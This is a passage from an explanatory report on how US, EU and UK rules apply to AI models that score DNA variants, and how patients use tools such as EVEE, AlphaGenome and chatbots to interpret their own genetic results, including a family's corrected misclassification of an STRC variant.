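The fourth criterion is still a useful guide to what any developer should disclose. The FDA recommends describing the data behind the software, the results of validation studies, and any patient groups in which its accuracy is untested or varies widely. In one FDA example, a program trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails the criterion, partly because doctors can't tell whether the developer kept the training and test data separate, or which facts about the patient drove the recommendation. Geneticists would face a similar problem if a developer published only a pooled AUROC.

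### Tests that laboratories build themselves

Many genetic tests are laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Laboratory-Developed Tests (LDTs)* (2025) notes that these tests increasingly include AI software. The FDA long claimed the power to regulate them as medical devices but generally chose not to use it.

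On 6 May 2024 the FDA issued a rule to end that practice. It lengthened the definition of a diagnostic product by ten words: "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory". Under the rule, laboratories would have needed FDA review before offering many of their tests, and would have had to meet requirements on manufacturing quality and on reporting patient harm.

A federal court in Texas vacated the rule on 31 March 2025. According to an article in the National Law Review, the court concluded that Congress had given FDA authority over "material things or products", and that a laboratory's own test is a professional service. FDA did not appeal, and on 19 September 2025 it deleted the ten words through a notice in the Federal Register (2025).

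A laboratory can therefore write a program that ranks variants, use it only in its own test, and report the results without asking FDA. But the ruling doesn't clearly cover all the software in the test. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, warns in *LDTs, IVDs, RUOs, reagents, collection kits, and analytical software* that software that interprets clinical data can need FDA's permission even when the test that uses it does not.

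### What laboratory certification checks

American clinical laboratories also need a certificate under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) administers. CLIA sets standards for staff and quality control. A laboratory that develops its own test must establish the test's accuracy, including its sensitivity and specificity.

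For a sequencing test, these figures mainly show whether the laboratory reads DNA correctly. Suppose a laboratory finds 9,990 of the 10,000 known variants in a reference sample, a sensitivity of 99.9%. If it then adds a model that ranks enhancer variants no better than chance, the sensitivity is still 99.9%, because the model doesn't affect how the laboratory reads DNA. But the test lacks clinical validity, meaning that its result doesn't reliably indicate whether a person has or will develop a disease. CLIA doesn't require a laboratory to demonstrate clinical validity for a predictor.

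Laboratory staff provide some protection, because an experienced specialist may refuse to rely on an untested score. ACMG describes clinical laboratories as accredited providers of professional services, whose staff can include specialists in classifying variants and analysing sequence data. But CLIA's main rules date from 1992, before laboratories sequenced whole genomes. CLIAC's *Next Generation Sequencing (NGS) Workgroup Meeting Summary Report* records that CLIAC, a federal advisory committee, set up a working group on the training that CLIA should require of people who interpret sequencing data. The government dissolved CLIAC in 2025.

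Other organisations fill part of the gap. New York State reviews some laboratory-developed tests before use, including their clinical validity, and some insurers ask for similar evidence before they pay. But a reviewer could approve a genome test based on its results for coding variants without examining its scores for enhancer variants.

CMS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention are considering changes to the CLIA regulations. On 16 July 2026 they asked the public how laboratories use AI to interpret results and how they check that the AI works. *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations* (2026), by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, reports that the agencies also asked which performance measures the current rules leave out, and gave clinical validity as one example. Comments closed on 14 September. The request did not change any rules, and the firm expects any formal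 proposals to take one to three years.

### When laboratories share software

The legal position is least certain when the laboratory that reports a result didn't develop the software that interprets it.

| How the laboratory obtains its predictor | Likely position in the United States | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Writes it and uses it only in its own test | FDA does not review the test | Whether using another developer's model changes this |
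| Buys interpretation software from a company | FDA regards the software as a device | Whether FDA will enforce its rules |
| Licenses an algorithm from another laboratory | Unclear | Whether the licence amounts to selling a test |
| Sends a variant file to an outside company | The software may be a device, but the company probably needs no CLIA certificate | Whether CMS will start to require one |

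The court defined a laboratory-developed test as the work of a single laboratory. Rubrum Advising's *A Court Vacates the LDT Rule, But Questions Remain for Test Developers* notes that this definition doesn't fit the business arrangements behind many tests. Pine Wood told Titus, in an interview for the pathology magazine *CAP Today*, that she hears every week from laboratories that want to license their tests to others for income. She warns that a laboratory can't simply do this and still call the result a laboratory-developed test. Licensing know-how that another laboratory uses to develop its own test may be acceptable, but the line between the two is unclear.

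Downloaded models raise a similar question. If a laboratory runs Evo 2 on its own computers and builds a classifier on top, it has designed only part of the test. It can reasonably argue that the whole test is its own service, particularly if it validated the combination itself. That argument would be weaker if it had bought a finished classifier.

Companies that only analyse data could escape oversight under both systems. According to Epstein Becker Green, most lawyers think such companies need no CLIA certificate because they never handle a patient's sample. FDA may regard their software as a device, but Arnold & Porter expects the agency to enforce its rules only in narrow cases, such as when a test could miss a life-threatening disease. CMS specifically mentions "facilities that review and interpret genetic data" in its request for comments, as quoted in Discoveries in Health Policy's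 *CMS RFI* (2026). *CMS Is Reopening the Boundary Between AI Medical-Device Software and Clinical Laboratories* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, suggests that which system applies may depend on who runs the algorithm, who checks it after an update and who releases the final result.

The *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act of 2026*, which Representative Neal Dunn introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 19 May 2026, would settle some of these questions. It would regulate laboratory-developed tests under CLIA rather than device law, even if the software runs outside the laboratory. It would also treat a company that analyses identifiable patients' sequencing data for clinical use as a laboratory. The bill will lapse if it does not become law before this Congress ends in January 2027.

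Two years after becoming law, the bill would require "reasonable assurance" of clinical validity for every laboratory-developed test in clinical use. That would be a real change, but a laboratory could meet the requirement with only one kind of documented evidence, such as published papers or case studies, and outside review would be optional. A laboratory might cite a paper showing that GPN-Star works well on average across non-coding variants, which would not establish that it works well on enhancer variants. To protect patients with enhancer variants, the government would have to require evidence for that class.

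### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU requires more evidence from commercial developers than CLIA requires from laboratories. Its In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation, which has applied since May 2022, covers software that interprets a patient's DNA for diagnosis. Human genetic tests belong to class C, the second-highest of four risk classes, so a company needs approval from an independent assessor called a notified body. The company must show that its product analyses DNA correctly, that the result is linked to the disease, and that the product works in the intended patients.

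Hospitals and other health institutions can make and use their own tests without a notified body, but they need a suitable quality system, and the tests must meet the regulation's general requirements for safety and performance. They can't produce these tests on an industrial scale or transfer them to a separate legal entity. A university hospital could therefore build GPN-Star into its own genome test, but it couldn't give the test to a hospital run by another organisation. Institutions will also have to explain why no equivalent commercial product meets their patients' needs, but a 2024 amendment postponed this requirement until the end of 2030.

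The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in products that a notified body must assess. These include managing risks, checking the quality of training data and providing for human oversight. The Act, adopted in 2024, set August 2027 as the starting date for these products, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028. The duties may not apply to a model that a hospital builds for its own patients, because they depend on whether a notified body must assess the product.

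The Act also exempts models that developers create and put into service solely for scientific research. The Next Web's *Google’s map of every possible DNA typo could speed up rare disease* (2026) cites a paper in *npj Digital Medicine* that calls this condition hard to apply, because a project's goals change and academic and commercial work often overlap. AlphaGenome Atlas, for example, is free for academics, and Google DeepMind plans to offer it to businesses through Google Cloud. The research exemption would not protect a company that sold diagnoses based on the atlas's scores.

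Great Britain still regulates diagnostic tests under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on older EU law. Manufacturers of most genetic tests declare their own compliance, so no outside body has to check a predictor's accuracy before sale. The regulations also exempt tests that a health institution makes and uses itself. In 2022 the government said it would introduce stricter risk-based classes. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation. The British classification guidelines described earlier limit how much weight a score can be given, but they are professional standards and not law.

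### What a developer's disclaimer does

Non-commercial organisations can download AlphaGenome free of charge if they accept Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025). The terms forbid using the model or its predictions for clinical purposes, and describe AlphaGenome as "not intended, validated, or approved for clinical use". The *AlphaGenome API Additional Terms of Service*, which cover access over the internet, contain the same ban.

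The ban is part of a contract, so if a hospital breaks it, Google can withdraw the hospital's right to use AlphaGenome and require it to delete its copies. The terms also limit Google's total liability to $500, as far as the law allows, so a hospital that relied on a wrong prediction could expect little compensation. Breaking the contract doesn't by itself break medical device law, and a more generous licence, even an open-source one that allows any use, wouldn't make a model legal to sell for diagnosis.

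The ban also covers material derived from AlphaGenome's predictions, so a laboratory can't avoid it by copying a score into its own database. A laboratory would probably breach the free terms by describing an AlphaGenome prediction in a patient's report, even if the report gave the prediction no weight, as the sample wording suggested earlier does. It would need a licence that allowed this, or a different model.

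Research on undiagnosed patients is harder to classify, because the terms don't define "clinical purposes". In the *DNM1* case, researchers used AVI to choose a variant and then tested its effect in cells. Using a prediction only to choose an experiment is easier to defend as research than using it to diagnose a patient. A hospital research team should still ask Google before returning such results to families.

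Paying for access would not remove the need for validation. Businesses can use the basic AlphaGenome model through Google Cloud, but when Google DeepMind announced the Atlas, it stated that AlphaGenome is not approved for any clinical use and made no exception for paying customers. A doctor who based surgery on a prediction despite this warning could struggle to defend the decision in court.

American suppliers put a separate label, "research use only", on products that they don't offer for diagnosis. FDA also considers how a company markets a product and how customers use it. If a company labelled a program "research use only" but told neurologists that it could find the cause of their patients' epilepsy, FDA could treat the program as an unauthorised device. FDA's written policy on these products fits DNA models poorly because, as Arnold & Porter notes, it predates the use of algorithms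 as an essential part of complex tests.

The label doesn't automatically stop a laboratory from using a research product in its own test, and many laboratories use research chemicals this way. But the laboratory must then show that the test works, and it can't cite the supplier's label as evidence.

A laboratory considering a commercial product built on a DNA foundation model should ask exactly what the regulator authorised. Authorisation for a sequencing test may cover only how well it reads DNA. Authorisation to interpret missense variants wouldn't show that the product works on variants in enhancers. A major update may also need a new review.

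### Would stricter review help patients?

According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, FDA justified the 2024 rule by pointing to the growing number of laboratory-developed tests and the harm that bad ones could do. The argument applies strongly to DNA models, because every laboratory that uses the same model gets the same errors. A regulator could require the developer to test each class of variant separately before the model affects any patient. Gonzalez and Newberger generally think FDA has been too cautious about low-risk software, but even they worry about risk scores that nobody has properly validated.

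Opponents of the rule argued that it would delay or prevent useful tests. AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025) explains that AABB, which represents blood banks and transfusion specialists, joined a coalition against the rule over fears that it would impose costs on laboratories, hold back innovation and harm patient care. The concern about cost is more serious for rare diseases, because a laboratory may have only a few patients a year among whom to divide the cost of a review. Models also change quickly, and a laboratory that needed permission for every update might keep using an old version with known faults.

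Whether a review is worth the delay depends on how many patients the software would help and how many it would mislead. Suppose a program would lead to 200 correct diagnoses and 20 wrong ones a year, and a one-year review would halve the errors. The delay would prevent 200 correct diagnoses and 20 wrong ones, a net loss of 180 if a missed diagnosis and a wrong one did equal harm. After that, the review would prevent 10 errors a year, so it would take 18 years to make up for that loss. It would take much less time if some of the wrong diagnoses led to unnecessary surgery, or if laboratories could later make most of the delayed diagnoses by reanalysing stored data. Nobody has reliable estimates of these numbers for enhancer variants.

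Regulators would also face the shortage of labels. To show with 95% confidence that a model flags at least 90% of pathogenic variants in a class, a developer needs 29 labelled pathogenic variants, and the model must flag all of them. Caron and Rausell's test set had only 13 pathogenic variants between genes and 9 downstream of genes. If regulators insisted on such evidence, they could keep every product for these regions off the market for years. If they accepted good results on coding variants instead, doctors might take a product's approval as proof that its scores for enhancer variants were reliable too.

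It would be better to make the requirements depend on what the developer claims for each class of variant. A program that only suggests which enhancer variants to investigate could go on sale quickly, with a clear statement that its accuracy on them is unknown. A program that calls enhancer variants pathogenic should have to wait until there is evidence of its accuracy on them. FDA already uses change control plans, in which a developer specifies future changes and how it will test them. For a DNA model, the plan could require the developer to retest every class after each update, in case an update that improves missense scores makes splicing or promoter scores worse.

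## How do patients use these models themselves?

A patient can now get a score for a variant without involving a doctor, a laboratory or a regulator, most simply by looking it up. EVEE has scores for the 4.2 million variants that Goodfire took from ClinVar, and it generates an explanation on request. AlphaGenome Atlas covers every possible single-letter change through a portal that, according to Google DeepMind, "requires zero coding skills". The company built the Atlas for researchers, but a patient can get the position to search for from a laboratory report.

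People with some programming skill can run a model themselves. A member of a forum for people with ME/CFS (myalgic encephalomyelitis, or chronic fatigue syndrome) posted download links for Evo 2 in a thread about *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. Anyone else can give a chatbot a laboratory report or a raw data file. WBHM's *ChatGPT saved my life* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that hundreds of millions of people consult ChatGPT about wellness every week. That figure doesn't show how many of them ask about their own DNA.

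### A variant that EVEE didn't cover

One family has published detailed notes on its attempts to find out whether a variant explains a child's hearing loss. The child is missing one copy of *STRC*, a gene needed for hearing, and the other copy has a missense variant that a hospital classified as uncertain. STRC Wiki's *EVEE (Evo Variant Effect Explorer)* describes how the family searched for the variant in EVEE in April 2026 and got the message "Variant not found". EVEE had no score for the variant because nobody had submitted it to ClinVar. EVEE is therefore least useful to families whose variant no laboratory has reported, and these families also have the least other evidence.

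Evo 2 can score a variant that isn't in ClinVar, but it wouldn't run on the family's Mac. The family found they could rent a suitable processor for $2 to $3. Goodfire had not released its trained probe, so running Evo 2 there would have given them only a likelihood score, which they couldn't have compared with EVEE's percentages for other *STRC* variants.

The family also ran AlphaGenome, which returned 54,276 scores for this variant, according to STRC Wiki. They called its splicing scores, which were above 0.997, "highly significant". These scores rank a variant against common ones, so a typical common variant would also get about 160 scores that high out of 54,276. The high scores recurred across tissues, but predictions for different tissues are closely related. SpliceAI scored the variant 0.00. The family's later summary, *Reclassification Evidence*, lists both results without explaining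 the conflict.

The evidence that the variant damages the protein is better. The family found that 37 of 38 tools predicted harm, though many of those tools use the same conservation data. In March 2026, with help from the chatbot Claude, they aligned the protein's sequences from nine mammals and found the same amino acid at the variant's position in all nine. They counted this as additional evidence, which raised the total to six points and moved the variant's classification to "likely pathogenic".

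About two weeks later, outside experts pointed out two mistakes, which STRC Wiki now explains. The family had used a criterion meant for affected relatives who share a variant, and they had none. They had also counted conservation twice, because the prediction tools already use it. Without the extra point, the variant has five points and is uncertain again. The correct total may be only four, because the family gave the variant's AlphaMissense score of 0.90 two points, while ClinGen's published calibration gives it one.

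The notes contain another error that would be hard for a non-specialist to spot. The family argued that the protein needs an electric charge at this position, partly because AlphaMissense supposedly scored a swap that preserves the charge as harmless, at 0.23. Their later summary gives that swap a score of 0.95, which removes this support.

The family corrected the classification publicly. The hospital, whose genetics panel meets only once a year, also told them the evidence was insufficient. According to the family, most gene therapy trials require a confirmed pathogenic variant, so they had a strong reason to keep looking for evidence. Their work produced a useful file for the panel, but they might still believe the wrong classification if the experts hadn't replied.

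### Three hundred variants on a forum

Members of the ME/CFS forum discussed a research project of their own in the thread *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome 2026 Avsec et al*. One member planned to use AlphaGenome to predict how each of about 300 variants changes gene activity in the brain, then look at the largest predicted effects. The variants had strong statistical links to ME/CFS in DecodeME, a large genetic study.

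Professional researchers use the model in much the same way. But neighbouring variants are often inherited together, so most of the 300 probably have no effect on the illness. Even among 300 harmless common variants, about three would score above the 99th percentile on any one track, and the member would be looking at many tracks. The forum could compare the results with scores for another 300 common variants from parts of the genome with no link to ME/CFS. If the top scores in both sets were similar, the original scores would be little evidence that any of those variants affect the illness. Higher scores in the original set could suggest a gene to study, but they couldn't tell any member why they are ill.

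### Diagnoses that a laboratory confirmed

AI has helped some families get a correct diagnosis. A Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima (2026) describes a mother who uploaded her son's photograph to Face2Gene, an app for health professionals that looks for facial signs of genetic disorders. The app suggested a rare condition that affects growth and bones. Genetic testing confirmed the condition in the boy and found it in his mother too. OpenAI reports another case, from 2025, in which a family that had waited three decades for a diagnosis got one in just over a month through an online service. The service uses AI to assess symptoms and offers free genetic tests.

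In both cases the AI worked from a face or a list of symptoms, and a laboratory then looked for the variant. Neither diagnosis relied on a patient interpreting a score from Evo 2, GPN-Star or AlphaGenome. The same article reports that Fidji Simo, a former OpenAI executive, used ChatGPT to analyse her whole genome, but it doesn't mention a resulting diagnosis.

Some of the success stories are weak evidence. The Decoder's *ChatGPT helped identify a genetic MTHFR mutation* repeats a popular Reddit post whose author credits ChatGPT with explaining a decade of symptoms. The poster also writes that 7% to 12% of people carry the variant. A chatbot that suggested it to every patient with unexplained symptoms would therefore be correct that the patient carries it about one time in ten, even if the variant never made anyone ill.

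The best evidence comes from a study with doctors in charge. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes how researchers gave the company's o3 Deep Research model the symptoms and filtered variant lists of 376 people whose cases specialists had failed to solve. The model's suggestions led to confirmed diagnoses for 18 of them (4.8%). Seven of the 18 had already received the diagnosis elsewhere, so the diagnosis was new for 11 people, or about 3% of the 376.

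NSGC Perspectives' *AI/ML in Genomics and Genetic Counseling Issue 10* summarises a commentary on this study by Finlayson and Rehm, who expect patients to reanalyse their own genomes increasingly often and want accredited experts to interpret the findings. The summary describes the study as needing "minimal expert input", which is misleading for anyone planning to try this at home, because at least two team members reviewed each candidate and a certified laboratory confirmed every diagnosis. The researchers didn't measure how much work the false leads caused or systematically test deep intronic variants. OpenAI warns that the study is not evidence that patients should use its models for diagnosis.

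### Variants that aren't there

A model will score any variant a patient enters, including one the patient doesn't have. Many consumer DNA tests use a chip that checks hundreds of thousands of chosen positions instead of sequencing the DNA. At each position, software sorts people into clusters according to the signal from the chip. Thousands of carriers form a clear cluster, but a single carrier appears as one point outside the main cluster, which can look the same as a measurement error.

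*Use of SNP chips to detect rare pathogenic variants* (Weedon, Jackson and colleagues, 2021) compared SNP chips with sequencing in 49,908 UK Biobank participants. The chips were more than 99% accurate for common variants. But for variants with a frequency below 1 in 100,000, sequencing confirmed only 16% of those the chips detected.

| Study | What the researchers checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
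| Tandy-Connor and colleagues, 2018 | Variants from consumer raw data that doctors sent to one laboratory in 2014–2016 | 40% were false positives |
| *False Alarms in Consumer Genomics*, 2020 | Raw data from five people | All five had false variants in medically important genes |
| Weedon and colleagues, 2021 | Pathogenic *BRCA1* and *BRCA2* findings in UK Biobank | 96% were false positives |
| Weedon and colleagues, 2021 | Raw data from 21 customers of 23andMe, 2012–2019 | 20 of the 21 had at least one false rare pathogenic variant |

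The 96% figure depends heavily on the chip. Weedon and colleagues found that 32 of 189 *BRCA* findings were real on the chip used for most participants, compared with 5 of 700 on the other. Newer software reads rare variants on these chips more accurately, according to *Novel genotyping algorithms for rare variants* (2022), but a patient with an old raw data file won't benefit unless the company reprocesses the original signals.

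The 40% figure comes from *False-positive results released by direct-to-consumer genetic tests* (Tandy-Connor, Guiltinan and colleagues, 2018), a study of only 49 patients. Doctors had chosen to send these variants for confirmation, so the figure isn't an error rate for consumer tests in general. *Next-generation nephrology*, a clinical review from 2025, nonetheless cites it as a general error rate. The laboratory confirmed all 13 findings of three well-known *BRCA* variants that are common in people of Ashkenazi Jewish ancestry, but of the 12 other *BRCA* findings, eight were false and four were real but harmless.

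The study also includes an early example of the problem with poorly labelled variant classes. A doctor was checking a patient for Ehlers–Danlos syndrome, a connective tissue disorder. An online service had reported five variants that supposedly increased the patient's risk, four of them deep in the introns of *COL5A1*. The laboratory classified three of these four as benign and one as uncertain. The fifth variant, in another gene, was harmless and wasn't in the patient's DNA.

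A better DNA model can't correct a chip's error and may make the false result more convincing. Companies put many rare variants on their chips because those variants are known to cause disease. If the chip reports one that the patient doesn't have, an accurate model will still give that variant a high score, and a chatbot will correctly explain why it is dangerous.

*Direct-to-consumer genetic testing*, a 2019 article in the BMJ, gives the example of a woman who sends her raw genetic data to an online service, which reports a harmful *BRCA1* variant. A surgeon books an operation before an NHS laboratory finds that she doesn't carry the variant. The operation is cancelled, but she remains anxious about cancer.

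Chips can also give false reassurance. In UK Biobank, chips missed 70 of the 107 people who had one of the pathogenic *BRCA* variants they were designed to detect. Sequencing is much more reliable for rare variants, but some genes are still hard to read accurately. *STRC* has a nearby non-working copy that is 99.6% identical, and software can assign a piece of sequence to the wrong copy.

### How good are the written explanations?

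Patients may find a written explanation more useful than a score. A language model graded EVEE's explanations 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 without Evo 2's results, but an expert panel or a clinical guideline had already classified all 154 variants in that test (each had at least three of ClinVar's four review stars). The test therefore provides little evidence about uncertain variants, which usually have no agreed mechanism to grade an explanation against. It also doesn't show how often a wrong pathogenicity score leads EVEE to write a plausible account of damage that doesn't exist.

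The *STRC* family's notes show how easily a good explanation can create too much confidence. EVEE's page for a variant that cuts the *STRC* protein short gave a score of 100% and correctly named the associated form of deafness, and the family concluded that the model "clearly understands STRC biology". But variants that cut a protein short are among the easiest to interpret, and the writing model could have taken the disease's name from the information about the gene.

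The family also looked up an uncertain missense variant, which scored 20%. EVEE listed its ten most similar variants, all with low scores, and they took this as evidence that the variant was harmless. All ten were also uncertain, so comparing the variant with them couldn't show whether the low scores were right.

Goodfire could run a more useful test by saving its explanations of uncertain variants now and waiting for laboratories to reclassify some of the variants. Geneticists who hadn't seen the scores could then grade the old explanations. In a second test, Goodfire should ask patients what they think an explanation means, because an accurate explanation can still mislead someone who reads "may disrupt splicing" as a diagnosis.

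### Can a chatbot judge the evidence?

A patient who asks a chatbot to classify a variant needs it to read papers and decide whether they meet the clinical criteria, not just explain biology. Queen, Zhang and Zou (2025) tested eight language models on this task in *CGBENCH*, using decisions by ClinGen's experts as the correct answers.

In one test, the models received a paper, a variant and a criterion, and classified the criterion as met or not met by the paper. GPT-4o did best overall. It classified as met 80% of the criteria that the experts had accepted, but also 56% of those they had rejected. The experts had accepted about 43% of the criteria in the test, so they agreed with only a little over half of GPT-4o's "met" classifications.

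Most of the models accepted evidence too readily. The same kind of mistake briefly got the *STRC* variant classified as "likely pathogenic", although the family's notes don't show whether Claude or a person chose the wrong criterion.

The models often gave wrong reasons for correct answers. In another test, Queen and colleagues looked at cases where GPT-4o had chosen the correct criterion. Its explanation matched the experts' in 49% of these cases, and in 70% after the researchers gave it 30 examples. A language model judged these matches too, and it sometimes disagreed with human reviewers.

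The eight models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are much more capable, so these error rates are probably out of date. But the test was easier than a patient's task in one respect, because the researchers supplied the right paper. There may be no paper on a new enhancer variant, and a chatbot may respond with general facts about the gene instead.

### Access, harm and other people's DNA

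Families have good reasons to use these tools anyway. Patients with rare diseases often wait five years or more for a diagnosis, according to the Wall Street Journal article. It also cites a study of 90 difficult cases in which two chatbots suggested the right diagnosis in 13% and 10% of them, compared with 5.6% for doctors who had reviewed the patients' records. Parents may notice things that busy doctors miss, and they can spend months on a single variant.

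But the same work can become a burden. Danielle Carnival, who leads the Undiagnosed Diseases Network Foundation, told the newspaper that "we put too much responsibility on the families to quickly become experts". *AI in Variant Analysis* (2026) warns that patients may also misread an uncertain result and become distressed or wrongly reassured.

A score is a reason to ask a doctor questions, not to start or refuse treatment, but many people may do more than ask questions. *False Alarms in Consumer Genomics Add to Public Fear* (2020) cites a survey in which about 59% of respondents said consumer test results would influence how they manage their health.

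Uploading DNA data also exposes relatives who haven't agreed to it. A parent and child share half their DNA, and so do full siblings on average. If a woman uploads a file showing a harmful *BRCA1* variant, she also reveals that each of her children has a one-in-two chance of carrying it. If parents publish their child's variant online, the child can't consent and may not be able to remove it as an adult. *Genetic Data Governance in Crisis* (2025) lists consent for relatives and children, and the use of genetic data in large language models, among the open questions.

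American privacy law offers patients limited protection. Riconda (2026), a genetic counsellor, explains in a guide for patients that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, may not apply when people enter their own data into a public AI tool. Another law, GINA, bans some genetic discrimination by employers and health insurers but doesn't cover every use of genetic information. Riconda advises patients to check whether a tool stores their data, trains on it or lets them delete it. A question about a single variant, without the patient's name or full report, reveals much less than a raw data file.

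### What to bring to a genetics clinic

The most useful document to bring is the original laboratory report, because it gives the exact variant and the version of the reference genome. Patients who have only a raw data file should say which company made it and whether the company used a chip or sequencing. They should also bring a list of symptoms with the age when each began, and a family history that includes healthy relatives.

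It also helps to bring the AI results, with the name and version of each tool, the date and the exact question asked. Patients should include the low scores as well as the alarming ones, because a geneticist who sees only the highest of 54,276 scores can't judge what it means. NSGC (2026), the professional society for US genetic counsellors, expects its members to verify information from any AI tools they use, and patients can ask for the same checks on results they bring themselves.

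These questions are worth asking at the appointment:

- Has a clinical laboratory confirmed that I carry this variant? If not, can it test a new sample?
- Do the gene and the pattern of inheritance fit my symptoms?
- How many classified variants of this kind has anyone used to check the score? For an enhancer variant, "hardly any" may be the honest answer.
- Does any of my evidence count the same thing twice?
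- Would my care change if the variant turned out to be harmful, and which test could settle it?
- Will the laboratory submit the variant to ClinVar, so that other families can find it?
- Who will start the next review, and when?
- Should any of my relatives have a test, and who should tell them?
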